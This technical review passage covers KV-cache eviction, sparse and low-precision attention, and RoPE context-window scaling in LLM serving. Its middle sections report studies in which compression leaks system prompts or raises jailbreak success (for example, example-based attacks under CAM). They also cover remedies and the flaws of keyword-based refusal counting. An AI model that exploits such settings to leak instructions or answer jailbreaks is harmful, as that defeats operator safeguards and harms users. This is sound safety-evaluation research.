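Deleting tokens can change a single attention head's output at a single decoding step only by a limited amount, which is simple to bound. With the full cache, token i has attention weight aᵢ and value vector vᵢ, and the head's output is o = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Let m be the deleted tokens' attention mass, the sum of their weights. After the deletion, softmax scales up the remaining weights proportionally so that they sum to one, and each becomes aᵢ/(1 − m).

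Now let k be the weighted average of the kept tokens' value vectors, and d the weighted average of the deleted ones:

- Output with the full cache: o = (1 − m)k + md
- Output after deletion: o′ = k
- Difference: o − o′ = m(d − k)

A weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them. If the largest value-vector norm, or length, is V, then k and d each have length at most V, and the distance between them is at most 2V. Therefore:

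‖o − o′‖ ≤ 2mV

The mass m is also the total variation distance between the head's attention weights before and after deletion. That distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, which is m because the deleted tokens lose m in total and the kept tokens gain m.

If the deleted tokens held 1% of the attention, the output changes by at most 2% of the length of the longest value vector. It changes that much only if the attention-weighted averages of the kept and deleted value vectors point in opposite directions and are both as long as the longest value vector. If the deleted text resembles the kept text, as with repeated filler, the output may hardly change even when the deleted tokens held a large share of the attention.

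The bound applies to one attention head with the same query, keys and values before and after tokens are dropped. It does not limit the change in the model's output distribution, because the model combines many heads over many layers, and a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

The bound also holds for only one query, and m can be completely different for the next. Suppose a rule against disclosure receives 0.1% of a head's attention while the model answers a question about an invoice. Deleting the rule changes that head's output by at most 0.002V. A few turns later, the user asks what the instructions are. With the full cache, the head would now put 60% of its attention on the rule, so the bound rises to 1.2V, which is too loose to be useful. The engine can't detect the problem, because it would need the deleted keys to calculate how much attention they would have received.

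H2O and SnapKV both use past attention to predict future attention. This is reasonable when the prompt contains a document and a question about it, but it works badly for instructions that apply only in certain circumstances, such as many of the rules in a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

### Ignored instructions and leaked system prompts

Chen, Geh and colleagues tested such instructions on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They used 541 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing in a particular language. Some kinds of instruction failed at much milder compression than others. When a prompt contained several instructions, for example, Llama 3 almost always wrote in the requested language under mild StreamingLLM compression, but it quickly got worse at this as the engine deleted more tokens.

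They then built system prompts from two parts, a rule telling the model not to disclose its instructions and a directive about how to answer, and compressed only the system prompt. In one test the user made an ordinary request, and in the other asked the model to repeat its instructions. They measured leakage with ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the original words that reappear in the reply in the same order.

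When the rule came first, the models kept following the directive even at high compression, but leakage rose sharply. At the highest compression levels, leakage fell again because the models retained too little of the text to repeat it. An operator who tested only whether the model did its job would have seen little wrong at the settings where it leaked most. When the rule came last, the models failed to follow the directive sooner instead, though the effects of the two orderings were not exactly symmetrical.

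The cause was largely which tokens survived. With a 100-token rule followed by a 300-token directive and a budget of half the tokens, StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 196. That is 4% of the rule and 65% of the directive. The other policies have biases of their own, including two that Chen, Geh and colleagues added to the comparison:

| Policy | What gives a token a high score | Instruction that tended to survive |
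|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | A place at the very start or near the end | The later one |
| H2O | High average attention from later tokens | The later one |
| SnapKV | High attention from the end of the prompt | The later one |
| TOVA | High attention from the last token | The rule against disclosure, in either position |
| K-Norm | A short key vector | The earlier one |

Deleting the same share of tokens from each instruction isn't enough. K-Norm came closest to doing this, but it still leaked and followed the directive poorly, apparently because it kept the wrong tokens within each instruction.

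Chen, Geh and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the total budget unchanged. The first, whitelisting, forces the policy to keep the words that forbid disclosure and specify the model's standard reply. The second, fair eviction, divides the budget among the instructions in proportion to their length, so about half of each part survives in the example above. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in directive accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, at compression levels from 40% to 70%. Fair eviction improved StreamingLLM by 0.22 on Llama 3 and 0.18 on Qwen, and SnapKV by about 0.05 on both. For H2O on Llama 3, the gain was 0.006, well within the reported spread.

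Both repairs require someone to mark the important text in advance, which is feasible for a fixed system prompt but hard for an ongoing conversation. The results also depend on the rule working before any tokens are dropped. The same pattern appeared on prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words, but on prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words the model leaked its instructions even with the full cache.

Gupta proposed a remedy similar to whitelisting in *The Safety Tax of Cache Compression* (2025), a report that accompanies a GitHub repository. According to the summary in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Gupta found that eviction reduced safety, and lessened this effect by pinning the tokens that state the policy so that the engine could not delete them.

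### Jailbreaks that fail and jailbreaks that succeed

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. *When Efficiency Meets Safety* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of jailbreak on four open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The tests used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, so each request counts for two percentage points. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for harmful compliance, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply got the highest possible score.

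The results for SnapKV include these:

| Type of attack | Model | Full cache | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimized text added to the request | Llama-2 | 54% | 16% (32 tokens) | 32% (128 tokens) |
| The same | Vicuna | 86% | 76% (32 tokens) | 80% (128 tokens) |
| Request rewritten as part of another task | Mistral | 90% | 30% (32 tokens) | 82% (256 tokens) |
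| Request in cipher | Qwen2.5 | 92% | 22% (10% budget) | 78% (50% budget) |
| Examples of a model complying | Llama-2 | 0% | 0% (128 tokens) | 0% (512 tokens) |
| The same | Mistral | 80% | 84% (128 tokens) | 88% (512 tokens) |

Compression blocked many attacks of the first three types. Ma and colleagues explain that these attacks work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request and towards the material around it. SnapKV deletes tokens that receive little attention, so it deletes the request. The researchers add that the optimized text was tuned against a model with a full cache and may not suit a compressed cache. An attacker who knew the operator's settings could presumably tune the text to match.

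This protection has limited value because a cache of 32 tokens holds about two sentences, and a model that has lost a harmful request would lose a harmless one just as easily. The protection was often much weaker with larger budgets, which are closer to what an operator could use. With 256 tokens, rewritten requests succeeded against Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 at rates at most 8 percentage points lower than with the full cache. Some protection remained in other cases. Against Llama-2, the same attack succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 27% with the full cache. With a 50% budget, the cipher attack succeeded against Mistral 32% of the time, compared with 54% with the full cache.

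Ma and colleagues also report a case in which compression caused a serious loss of safety. An attack using examples of compliance never succeeded against Llama-2 with a full cache, but it succeeded for 34% of requests under CAM with a 512-token budget. CAM merges tokens by adding the value vectors of those it is about to drop to the value vectors of those it keeps. The attack still failed every time under SnapKV, which evicts tokens without merging them, so the increase is evidence about merging, not eviction.

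Most of the damage came from merging in the first two layers. Merging in the first layer alone gave a success rate of 6%, and merging in the first and second gave 34%. Ma and colleagues' repair, Safe-CAM, makes a head less likely to merge the more it has already merged. This brought the rate back to zero. Ordinary CAM also badly damaged Llama-2's general ability. With a 1,024-token budget, the model's score on questions about scientific papers fell from 20.18 to 0.88, while with Safe-CAM it was 18.92. An operator who ran a basic accuracy test would probably have rejected ordinary CAM.

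*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under FastKV, a method closer to eviction. FastKV processes every token up to a chosen layer and passes only a fraction of them, 25% in this test, to the layers above. A second language model wrote the jailbreak prompts. When that model was another copy of Llama, the average success rate over ten random seeds rose from 44.0% with the full cache to 50.6% with FastKV. When it was Mistral NeMo, the rate rose from 29.9% to 63.2%.

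Ni and Lao call their explanation "refusal-evidence dilution". They argue that the text surrounding a harmful request attracts most of the attention, so the compression method drops tokens of the request itself. The later layers then have too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal, and the attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues start from the same observation but conclude that dropping the request makes the attack fail, because the remaining tokens no longer specify what the model should do.

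Both could be right for different methods. FastKV's early layers process the full request, and the surviving tokens may carry enough of its meaning for the model to comply. The two studies also define a successful jailbreak differently. Ni and Lao count any reply that contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I apologize", so they would count a confused reply to a half-deleted request as a success. Ma and colleagues would count it as a failure, and they warn that phrase matching produces many false positives under compression.

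Ni and Lao's remedy is to change the scores that decide which tokens survive. They average the keys of harmful prompts at layer 15, do the same for harmless prompts with similar wording, and take the difference as a "harm anchor". This direction separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. During prefill, a token's score becomes:

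score = a − λ · ā · h

Here a is the token's attention-based importance, ā is the average importance, h measures how far the token's key points in the harmful direction beyond a threshold, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first four tokens and the 30% with the highest importance are exempt.

In a sweep of penalty strengths with one random seed, the success rate fell from 68% without the penalty to 13% with λ = 10. The average score on LongBench fell from 47.64 to 46.57, compared with 49.23 for the full cache. With stronger penalties the success rate rose again, to 55% at λ = 100 and 78% at λ = 300, which is higher than with no penalty. Ni and Lao attribute the increase to the loss of tokens that carry the main content of the prompt.

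The remedy's penalty makes tokens associated with harm more likely to be dropped. If attacks succeed because the model loses evidence of harm, dropping more of that evidence should help the attacker, so the improvement fits Ma and colleagues' explanation better than Ni and Lao's own. At the 25% budget used in the first comparison, the exempt 30% would fill the whole budget, and the penalty could never change which tokens survive. The reported improvement therefore requires a larger budget or a smaller exemption.

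### Refusals without the usual phrases

Chen, Zhou and colleagues examined whether different ways of counting refusals agree when an engine compresses the cache. Their main test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 200 harmful prompts. Each prompt contained safety instructions, 2,048 tokens of harmless filler and the harmful request. The filler stands in for retrieved documents or a long conversation. After a full prefill, the model answered once with the whole cache and once with only the first four tokens and the last 30%. The model decoded all answers greedily.

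A keyword counter searched the answers for standard refusal phrases. Two models also scored the same answers. The main classifier was a 13-billion-parameter model that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the other was a small Llama model.

| Measure | Full cache | After eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals by keyword | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusals by HarmBench classifier | 99.0% | 99.5% |
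| Refusals by Llama judge | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The keyword counter found 35 fewer refusals, while the counts from both model-based judges barely changed. A human annotator then read 56 answers on which the keyword counter and the HarmBench classifier disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53 and with the keyword counter on three. The annotator and the classifier both labeled 51 of those 53 answers as refusals, which the keyword counter had missed. A second annotator read 30 of the 56 answers and gave 28 of them the same label as the first annotator.

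Most of these answers were soft refusals, in which the model gave no harmful help but did not use a standard phrase such as "I cannot assist". Eviction had changed the wording of refusals far more than their frequency.

The test was fairly mild in one respect. The last 30% of the prompt is more than 600 tokens, so the harmful request at the end survived intact, while the engine deleted most of the safety instructions and filler. The mathematics questions also came at the end, so the model's unchanged accuracy on them shows that it could still use recent text, but not whether it could use earlier text.

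Chen, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison under other conditions. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell after eviction, with negative numbers meaning that it rose.

| Condition | Fall by keyword | Fall by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| No filler | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 512 tokens of filler | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| No safety instructions | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| SnapKV at the same budget | 0.0 | −0.5 |
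| 4-bit weights | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Official HarmBench prompts | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The loss of the safety instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the keyword rate fell just as much when the prompt had no safety instructions. Protecting more tokens at the start of the prompt helped only partly, raising the keyword rate from 80.5% with four protected tokens to 87.5% with 64, with no further improvement at 128. These results suggest that pinning a policy statement, as Gupta proposed, would not restore the model's usual wording, but they don't show whether pinning prevents harmful answers.

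The Llama result is the most dramatic but also the least certain. After eviction, Llama's refusal rate was 39% by keyword matching and 100% by the classifier, so the two methods disagreed on 122 of the 200 answers. The annotator read only 56 disagreements in all, and the claim that Llama still refused every request therefore rests mainly on the classifier.

Keyword counts are therefore unreliable for comparing serving configurations, because the share of refusals they miss can change with the configuration, and then the errors don't cancel out. In the main test, the keyword count was 1 point below the classifier's with the full cache and 19 points below it after eviction. A refusal flip rate calculated from the keywords would be at least 18%, while the classifier found almost no flips. An operator who monitors safety with keywords could raise a false alarm after turning on eviction.

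The same doubt applies to Ni and Lao's results. The increase from 29.9% to 63.2% could include soft refusals and confused replies as well as harmful answers. The fall from 68% to 13% could be partly due to stock phrases returning, since Ni and Lao report that compression can push a model into formulaic safety messages unrelated to the question. Their findings may well be correct, but someone would need to rescore the answers with a stronger judge to know how large the effects are.

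The HarmBench classifier checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request, so it counts an incoherent reply as safe. A classifier rate near 100% therefore shows that the model gave almost no harmful help, but not that it understood the requests and declined them.

On the official HarmBench prompts, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, or from 194 prompts to 185, and the keyword rate fell from 91.0% to 86.5%, so the loss of refusals was not just a change in wording. Chen, Zhou and colleagues' statistical test on the classifier's verdicts gave a p-value of 0.035. With a net change of nine prompts, that value corresponds to 12 refusals turning into answers and three answers turning into refusals. The refusal flip rate would then be 12 out of 194, or about 6%, well above the changes of up to 2.4% that Kadadekar recorded from batching alone. The evidence is still thin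 because it comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, and this was one of nine such comparisons, so a single result at that level could be chance.

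## Sparse and low-precision attention

Sparse attention uses only some of the stored tokens at each step, while low-precision attention uses every token but does the arithmetic in fewer bits. Both methods save time, but they delete nothing from the KV cache and don't make it smaller.

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines sparsity as the share of query–key pairs that the engine doesn't compute, so at a sparsity of 0.9 it computes a tenth of them. The attention-mass bound from the section on eviction also applies to skipped tokens, but unlike a deleted token, a token skipped at one step can be attended to at the next.

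Approximating attention during prefill slightly changes the keys and values stored in the cache, because each layer works on the output of the layer below. These changes affect the whole answer even if decoding uses full attention.

### Reading the prompt with MInference

During prefill, every token attends to all earlier tokens, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. *MInference 1.0* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model needs 30 minutes to process a million tokens on one A100 GPU. Much of this work has little effect. In one 128,000-token prompt, about 4,000 tokens received 96.8% of the attention. The same positions received only 83.7% in another prompt, so an engine has to choose them separately for each prompt.

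MInference assigns each attention head one of three patterns in advance, choosing the one that comes closest to full attention on a reference text when all three use the same amount of computation.

| Pattern | What the head computes | How the engine chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| A-shape | Attention to the first tokens and a window of recent ones | Fixed positions |
| Vertical-slash | Attention to certain tokens from everywhere, and to tokens at certain distances back | Attention from the last 64 tokens of the prompt |
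| Block-sparse | Certain blocks of 64 queries by 64 keys | The average query and average key of each block |

For a vertical-slash head, the engine computes the attention weights from the prompt's last 64 tokens to the whole prompt. It sums these weights by token and by distance, keeps the tokens and distances with the highest totals, and applies that selection to every query in the prompt. Like SnapKV, this method relies on attention from the end of the prompt to identify what matters. If a contract defines a term on page 3 and uses it only on page 40, the definition may get little weight from the last 64 tokens, and the model then processes page 40 without it.

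Block averages can also hide a single high-scoring key. If one key in a block scores 10 with the current query and the other 63 score zero, the average is about 0.16, so the block looks unimportant even though it may contain the token most relevant to the query.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks, and InfiniteBench, which mixes synthetic and realistic ones. Decoding used full attention throughout. Each cell gives the score with full attention, then with MInference:

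| Model | RULER average | RULER at 128,000 tokens | InfiniteBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-262K | 84.4, 87.0 | 72.2, 77.6 | 38.2, 38.8 |
| GLM-4-9B-1M | 88.0, 89.6 | 80.8, 84.0 | 46.7, 47.0 |
| Yi-9B-200K | 78.1, 74.7 | 62.9, 56.9 | 37.5, 37.7 |

Two models scored higher on RULER with the approximation, but that is still a change from their reference configuration. Yi lost 6 points at the longest context length, which an operator who tested only on InfiniteBench would have missed. The approximation made prefill 1.8 times as fast at 100,000 tokens and 10 times as fast at a million. Nawrot and colleagues report that Alibaba deployed the vertical-slash pattern in its Qwen2.5-1M models and that vLLM includes it.

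### Decoding with Quest

In decoding there is only one new query at a time, so the engine can afford to choose tokens for that query alone. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Quest*, divide the cache into pages, typically of 16 tokens. For each page, the engine records the smallest value mᵢ and the largest value Mᵢ that the keys take in each channel i. When a query q arrives, the page's score is:

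score = Σᵢ max(qᵢmᵢ, qᵢMᵢ)

Quest stores the minimum and maximum of each key channel for every page of the KV cache, and uses them to compute an upper bound on the dot product between the query and any key in the page. The engine loads the pages with the highest bounds, up to a fixed budget, and computes ordinary attention over them. With 16-token pages and a budget of 4,096 tokens in a 64K text, it reads the equivalent of one-sixteenth of the cache to score the pages and another sixteenth to compute attention, or an eighth in total. Quest leaves the first two layers dense because attention there is spread over most of the text.

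The score can overrate a page because it may combine the best entries of different tokens. For a query of (2, −1), a page with keys (1, 1) and (3, 3) has true dot products of 1 and 3, but its score is 6 − 1 = 5. Another page, whose keys are both (2, 0), has a score of 4, which is also its true dot product. If the budget allows only one page, Quest loads the first, even though the second has the better match.

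Tang and colleagues hid a passkey in 10,000 tokens of irrelevant text and asked the model for it only after the text was in the cache. With a budget of 64 tokens, Quest found the passkey 99% of the time, while H2O and StreamingLLM, which had to discard text before the question arrived, each found it 1% of the time. In a 100,000-token text, Quest needed a budget of 1,024 tokens to reach 96%.

A passkey is easy to retrieve, however. In *BLASST*, Yuan, Shinn and colleagues (2025) tested Quest on Qwen3-8B. Quest scored 56.23 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, against 91.90 for full attention, and 94.18 on MATH500, against 95.87. They were comparing Quest with their own method, and they caution that methods built for different purposes are hard to compare directly.

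### Skipping blocks with a threshold

That method is the basis of skip-softmax attention in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving engine. It works in both prefill and decoding and makes no advance estimate of which tokens matter. FlashAttention already processes keys in blocks and keeps track of the highest attention score so far. Skip-softmax adds one check per block:

1. Compute the block's attention scores as usual.
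2. Subtract the highest score so far from the highest score in the block.
3. If the result is below ln λ, where λ is a small threshold, skip the rest of the work for this block.

When the engine skips a block, it doesn't compute the exponentials or multiply by the value vectors. In decoding, it also avoids loading those vectors from memory. With λ = 0.001, ln λ is about −6.9, and every token in a skipped block would have had an attention weight below 0.001.

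Unlike MInference and Quest, this method computes every score, so it can't miss a single strong match. It can still lose many weak ones, because the threshold λ limits the weight of each skipped token but not their total. Yuan, Shinn and colleagues set λ = a/L, where L is the length of the text and a is a constant calibrated for each model. If the engine skips half the tokens, their total weight is below a/2. In calibration runs for decoding with Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity, a ranged from 4.6 to 11.7, which puts the limit between 2.3 and 5.9. Attention weights sum to one, so this limit has no effect. The paper's error bound also omits the effect of rescaling the remaining weights, which would double the bound. The evidence for the method therefore comes from benchmarks.

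At a target sparsity of 75%, no reported score for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B fell by more than 0.8 points on RULER, LongBench v2 or three reasoning tests. The reasoning tests used a majority vote over 10 or 20 samples, which can hide changes in individual answers. On a code-search task with 200,000-token inputs, a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.838. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy held up until sparsity reached about 60–70%, then fell sharply.

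NVIDIA's *Accelerating Long-Context Inference with Skip Softmax Attention* shows that the operator turns on skip softmax by setting a threshold factor, which can differ between prefill and decoding. The factor is divided by the context length to give the threshold λ, because a fixed λ would approximate long prompts much more heavily than short ones. With λ fixed at 0.001, Yuan, Shinn and colleagues measured a sparsity of 23% at 4,000 tokens and 75% at 64,000. Calibration kept sparsity between 47% and 54%. At about 50% sparsity, attention ran 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast on Blackwell GPUs, but the whole serving system gained only about 10% in a test with 10,000-token inputs.

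### Which tasks fail first

Nawrot and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested six methods that require no training, including vertical-slash and block-sparse attention for prefill, Quest for decoding, and SnapKV as an example of eviction. The models came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families and had between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Inputs ranged from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens and sparsity went up to 0.95. The nine tasks fall into groups that fail at very different points:

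| Kind of task | Examples | Where accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one document | Reading comprehension among distracting documents | Little loss even at 0.95 |
| Several facts at once | Four values from a long list; 16 questions about a story | Substantial loss at 0.8–0.9 |
| Evidence spread over the text, or linked in a chain | The most frequent words; chapters in which nobody buys anything; variables defined by other variables | Loss at 0.5–0.67 for some methods |

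Counting, filtering and multi-step tracing therefore fail first. This is expected because the methods select a few important tokens, and these tasks may depend on many. The best method also depends on the task. In prefill, vertical-slash was better at finding specific facts, and block-sparse was better at tracing and filtering. Quest was the most robust decoding method overall, although it could do badly on lists of random strings, whose keys are hard to tell apart.

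The models tolerated more sparsity on longer texts. At 0.95 sparsity, they lost about 33% of their average score at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000. To keep the loss near 20%, the engine needed about a tenth of the tokens (roughly 1,600) at the shortest length and a twentieth (roughly 3,300) at the longest, so a budget fixed at 1,600 tokens would have been too small for longer texts.

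Whether a larger model tolerates sparse attention better depends on the task. On easy retrieval tasks at a sparsity of 0.95, Qwen 2.5 72B lost 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the 7B model lost 0.50. On variable tracing and story filtering, the 72B model lost 0.21 and the 7B model only 0.03. The larger model scored much higher on these tasks with full attention, so its score had further to fall. Even so, large sparse models often beat small dense ones that use the same amount of compute, which is a fair comparison for an operator who would otherwise have to serve a smaller model.

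Yuan, Shinn and colleagues conclude instead that the loss depends mainly on sparsity, not on the dataset or the length. They tested only skip-softmax, on three synthetic tasks with one 8B model, so Nawrot and colleagues' broader study is a better general guide. That study did not include skip-softmax, however, and the two papers' sparsity figures are not equivalent. Skip-softmax computes all the query–key scores and counts the blocks it skips afterwards, so its sparsity is zero by Nawrot and colleagues' definition.

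### Low-precision arithmetic in SageAttention

vLLM's FP8 attention uses 8 bits for both of attention's matrix products, queries by keys and attention weights by values. *SageAttention* (2024) describes a more cautious design, which rounds queries and keys to 8-bit integers for the first product and keeps the second in 16-bit floating point. It rounds during the computation, so the stored cache can stay at 16 bits.

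The outlier channels in the keys are again the main obstacle. SageAttention removes much of the problem by subtracting the average key, k̄, from every key before rounding. For any query q:

q·(k − k̄) = q·k − q·k̄

The last term is the same for every token, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output, so the subtraction itself has no effect on the result. It does reduce rounding error. For example, if a channel ranges from 11.4 to 12.9 and averages 12.1, it ranges from −0.7 to 0.8 after the subtraction. If this channel sets the scale for 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, the gap between levels shrinks from about 0.1 to 0.006.

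Some error remains because the engine still rounds the queries and the centred keys. Subtracting the average also doesn't help with tokens that differ from it. The Llama-2-7B tokens with unusually small keys in the outlier channels would become outliers, since 0.3 minus 12.1 is −11.8, forcing coarser rounding on every number that shares their scale. Softmax then exponentiates any error in the scores, as it does with a quantized cache. Low-precision attention keeps every token but slightly changes all the weights, unlike sparse attention, which preserves the relative weights of the tokens it doesn't remove.

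*SageAttention3* (2025) quantizes attention to 4-bit floating point, with small groups of numbers sharing a scale. On an RTX 5090 GPU, it ran five times as fast as the fastest version of FlashAttention. The paper reports no loss on end-to-end quality metrics, but these do not measure the output distribution directly. It also reports that 8-bit attention in training caused no loss in fine-tuning but had some limitations in pretraining.

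In at least one common library, operators have to turn these approximations on. FlashInfer provides attention routines that serving engines call, and one of its prefill functions for DeepSeek-style attention accepts a skip-softmax threshold and SageAttention scale factors. Both are optional and empty by default.

### Sparse attention as the reference configuration

All the methods described so far change a model after its developer has finished training it. Some developers build sparse attention into their models from the start. In Gemma 3, for example, five of every six layers attend only to a window of 1,024 recent tokens. DeepSeek added its version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, partway through, using continued training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that this is the model's only architectural change from its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus.

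A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ·kₛ)

The sum runs over a few small heads, which have their own queries qⱼ but share the key kₛ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the model computes the weights wⱼ from the current token. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. The indexer still processes the whole text, but it needs little compute because it uses small vectors and FP8 arithmetic.

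*IndexCache* (2026) describes the training in two stages. First, the rest of the model stays frozen while the indexer learns to match the full attention distribution in each layer by minimizing the KL divergence between the two. Then selection is switched on and the whole model trains with it, so the other weights adapt to using only the selected tokens. Post-training methods like Quest do not adapt the weights this way. Yuan, Shinn and colleagues found a similar benefit on a smaller scale when fine-tuning with skip-softmax switched on reduced the accuracy loss by a factor of up to 1.7.

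When DeepSeek made the change, it compared V3.2-Exp, an experimental release with the same architecture as V3.2, against V3.1-Terminus. It reported similar benchmark results on short and long inputs and closely matched ratings from users who compared the models' answers. Each model used the attention it was trained for, so these results don't show what would happen if an operator ran V3.2 with full attention. That would depart from the reference configuration because the final weights were trained to work with 2,048 selected tokens, even though full attention takes more computation and might seem safer.

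Operators can also make a model attend to fewer tokens than it did in training. NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention* shows that TensorRT-LLM lets them change the number of selected tokens. Its sample code uses 64 and notes that the right value depends on the model and the use. An operator who copied that number for V3.2 would give each query one thirty-second of the tokens it had in training.

Another way to save time is to run the indexer in only some layers and reuse its choices in the others. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports results for V3.2 at settings from 1/2 to 1/32, apparently the share of layers that still run their own indexer. At 1/4, without further training, scores on LongBench, RULER and LongBench v2 fell by 0.3, 0.9 and 1.6 points, all within the margin of error. At 1/32, they fell by 2.7, 8.6 and 29.8 points. Training by distillation reduced the LongBench v2 loss at 1/32 to 5.2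 points.

*Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how outside researchers trained a lightning indexer for four Llama 3 models without changing the original weights. The indexer learned to keep the sparse model's output close to the dense model's. Although this involves training, the reference configuration is still full attention because Meta released the models that way.

### Refusals

The effect of sparse and low-precision attention on refusals is unknown. The comparisons of MInference, Quest and skip-softmax described above measured accuracy and speed, and none of Nawrot and colleagues' nine tasks involves a refusal. A brief literature search found no measurement of refusals or jailbreak success under sparse attention. The vLLM study of FP8 attention did not count refusals either.

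The eviction results can't fill this gap, because a sparse method can return to a safety instruction that eviction would have deleted, but it can also skip the instruction at the step where it matters. Measuring the effect would require running the same harmful prompts with full and approximate attention, using batch-invariant routines and a judge model to score the answers.

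## Stretching the context window at serving time

Sparse and low-precision attention reduce the resources needed to process long inputs, but a model can still fail on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Context extension addresses this by changing the position encoding. Some developers make this change and then train the model further. An operator can also make it without training by setting a scale factor when starting the engine, which usually changes the model's answers to short prompts too.

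### Rotary position embeddings

The dot product of a plain query and key carries no information about where their tokens stand in the text. Most open models add it with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. For vectors of length D and a constant b called the base, often 10,000, pair i (counting from 0) has this frequency in radians per token:

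θᵢ = b^(−2i/D)

Let φ be the angle between a query's pair and a key's pair before rotation. With the query at position m and the key at position n, the pair then adds this amount to the attention score, apart from the usual division by √D:

|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θᵢ)

Token positions affect attention only through the difference m − n, which is the distance between the two tokens, so their absolute positions in the text don't matter.

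A vector of length 128 has 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian, or 57°, per token and completes a circle about every six tokens. The slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to complete one. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) point out in *YaRN* that the slow pairs never complete a circle within the training length, so longer distances produce angles that never occurred in training. In Llama 2, which Meta trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by at most 27° during training. If φ is zero, its cosine stays between 1 and 0.89. At a distance of 16,384 tokens, the pair has turned by 108° and its cosine is −0.32, so a contribution that was always positive in training becomes negative. The fast pairs don't have this problem because they went through every angle many times in training.

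### Three ways to slow the rotation

The common methods all use a scale factor s, the desired context length divided by the training length. Stretching Llama 2 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens requires s = 4.

Position interpolation divides every position by s. With s = 4, token 16,384 gets position 4,096, which brings the slow pairs back into their trained range. But neighbouring tokens are now a quarter as far apart. The fastest pair turns only 14° from one token to the next, and the model has more trouble telling the order of nearby words.

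NTK-aware scaling, named after the neural tangent kernel theory that inspired it, leaves the positions alone and raises the base:

b′ = b · s^(D/(D−2))

With s = 4 and D = 128, the base goes from 10,000 to about 40,900. The fastest pair keeps its frequency, the slowest turns four times more slowly, and the others fall in between. This protects local word order, but some of the slow pairs don't slow down enough. One of them slows by a factor of only 3, so by token 16,384 it has turned as far as it originally did by token 5,450, which is past the training limit. Operators have to set s higher than the ratio of the target length to the training length.

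YaRN treats the frequencies separately:

1. For each pair, count the turns r that it makes within the training length.
2. If r is above 32, leave the frequency alone. If r is below 1, divide it by s.
3. In between, blend the two: θ′ = (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ, where γ = (r − 1)/31.
4. Multiply all attention scores by (0.1 ln s + 1)².

Peng and colleagues recommend the limits of 1 and 32 for Llama models. They found the formula in the last step by testing which multiplier gave LLaMA models the lowest perplexity at each s. For s = 4, the multiplier is about 1.30. The engine applies it without extra computation by multiplying the rotated queries and keys by 1.14 each.

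For Llama 2 at s = 4, the methods slow the pairs by these factors:

| Method | Fastest pair | Middle pair | Slowest pair | Multiplier on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| NTK-aware scaling | 1 | 2.0 | 4 | None |
| YaRN | 1 | 2.6 | 4 | 1.30 |

### Short prompts under a fixed factor

None of these formulas depends on the length of the prompt. With static scaling, the operator sets s when the engine starts, and the engine uses the same s for a ten-word question and a whole book.

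For a very short prompt, most of the change under YaRN comes from the multiplier. vLLM's example for a small Qwen3 model uses a base of 1,000,000, a training length of 32,768 and s = 4. With the Llama limits, 24 of the 64 pairs keep their frequency, 24 turn four times more slowly, and 16 fall in between. Over a 200-token prompt, slowing the pairs has little effect because even the fastest of the fully slowed pairs turns by only 0.5° instead of 2°. The multiplier still applies in full. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, the multiplier raises its attention from 7.4 to 13.4 times the other's.

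The slower rotations also matter closer to the training length. Peng and colleagues measured this on LLaMA-7B, an older model with a training length of 2,048 tokens, and did not train it further. Its perplexity on 2,048-token windows was 4.05 before any scaling.

| Scale factor | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
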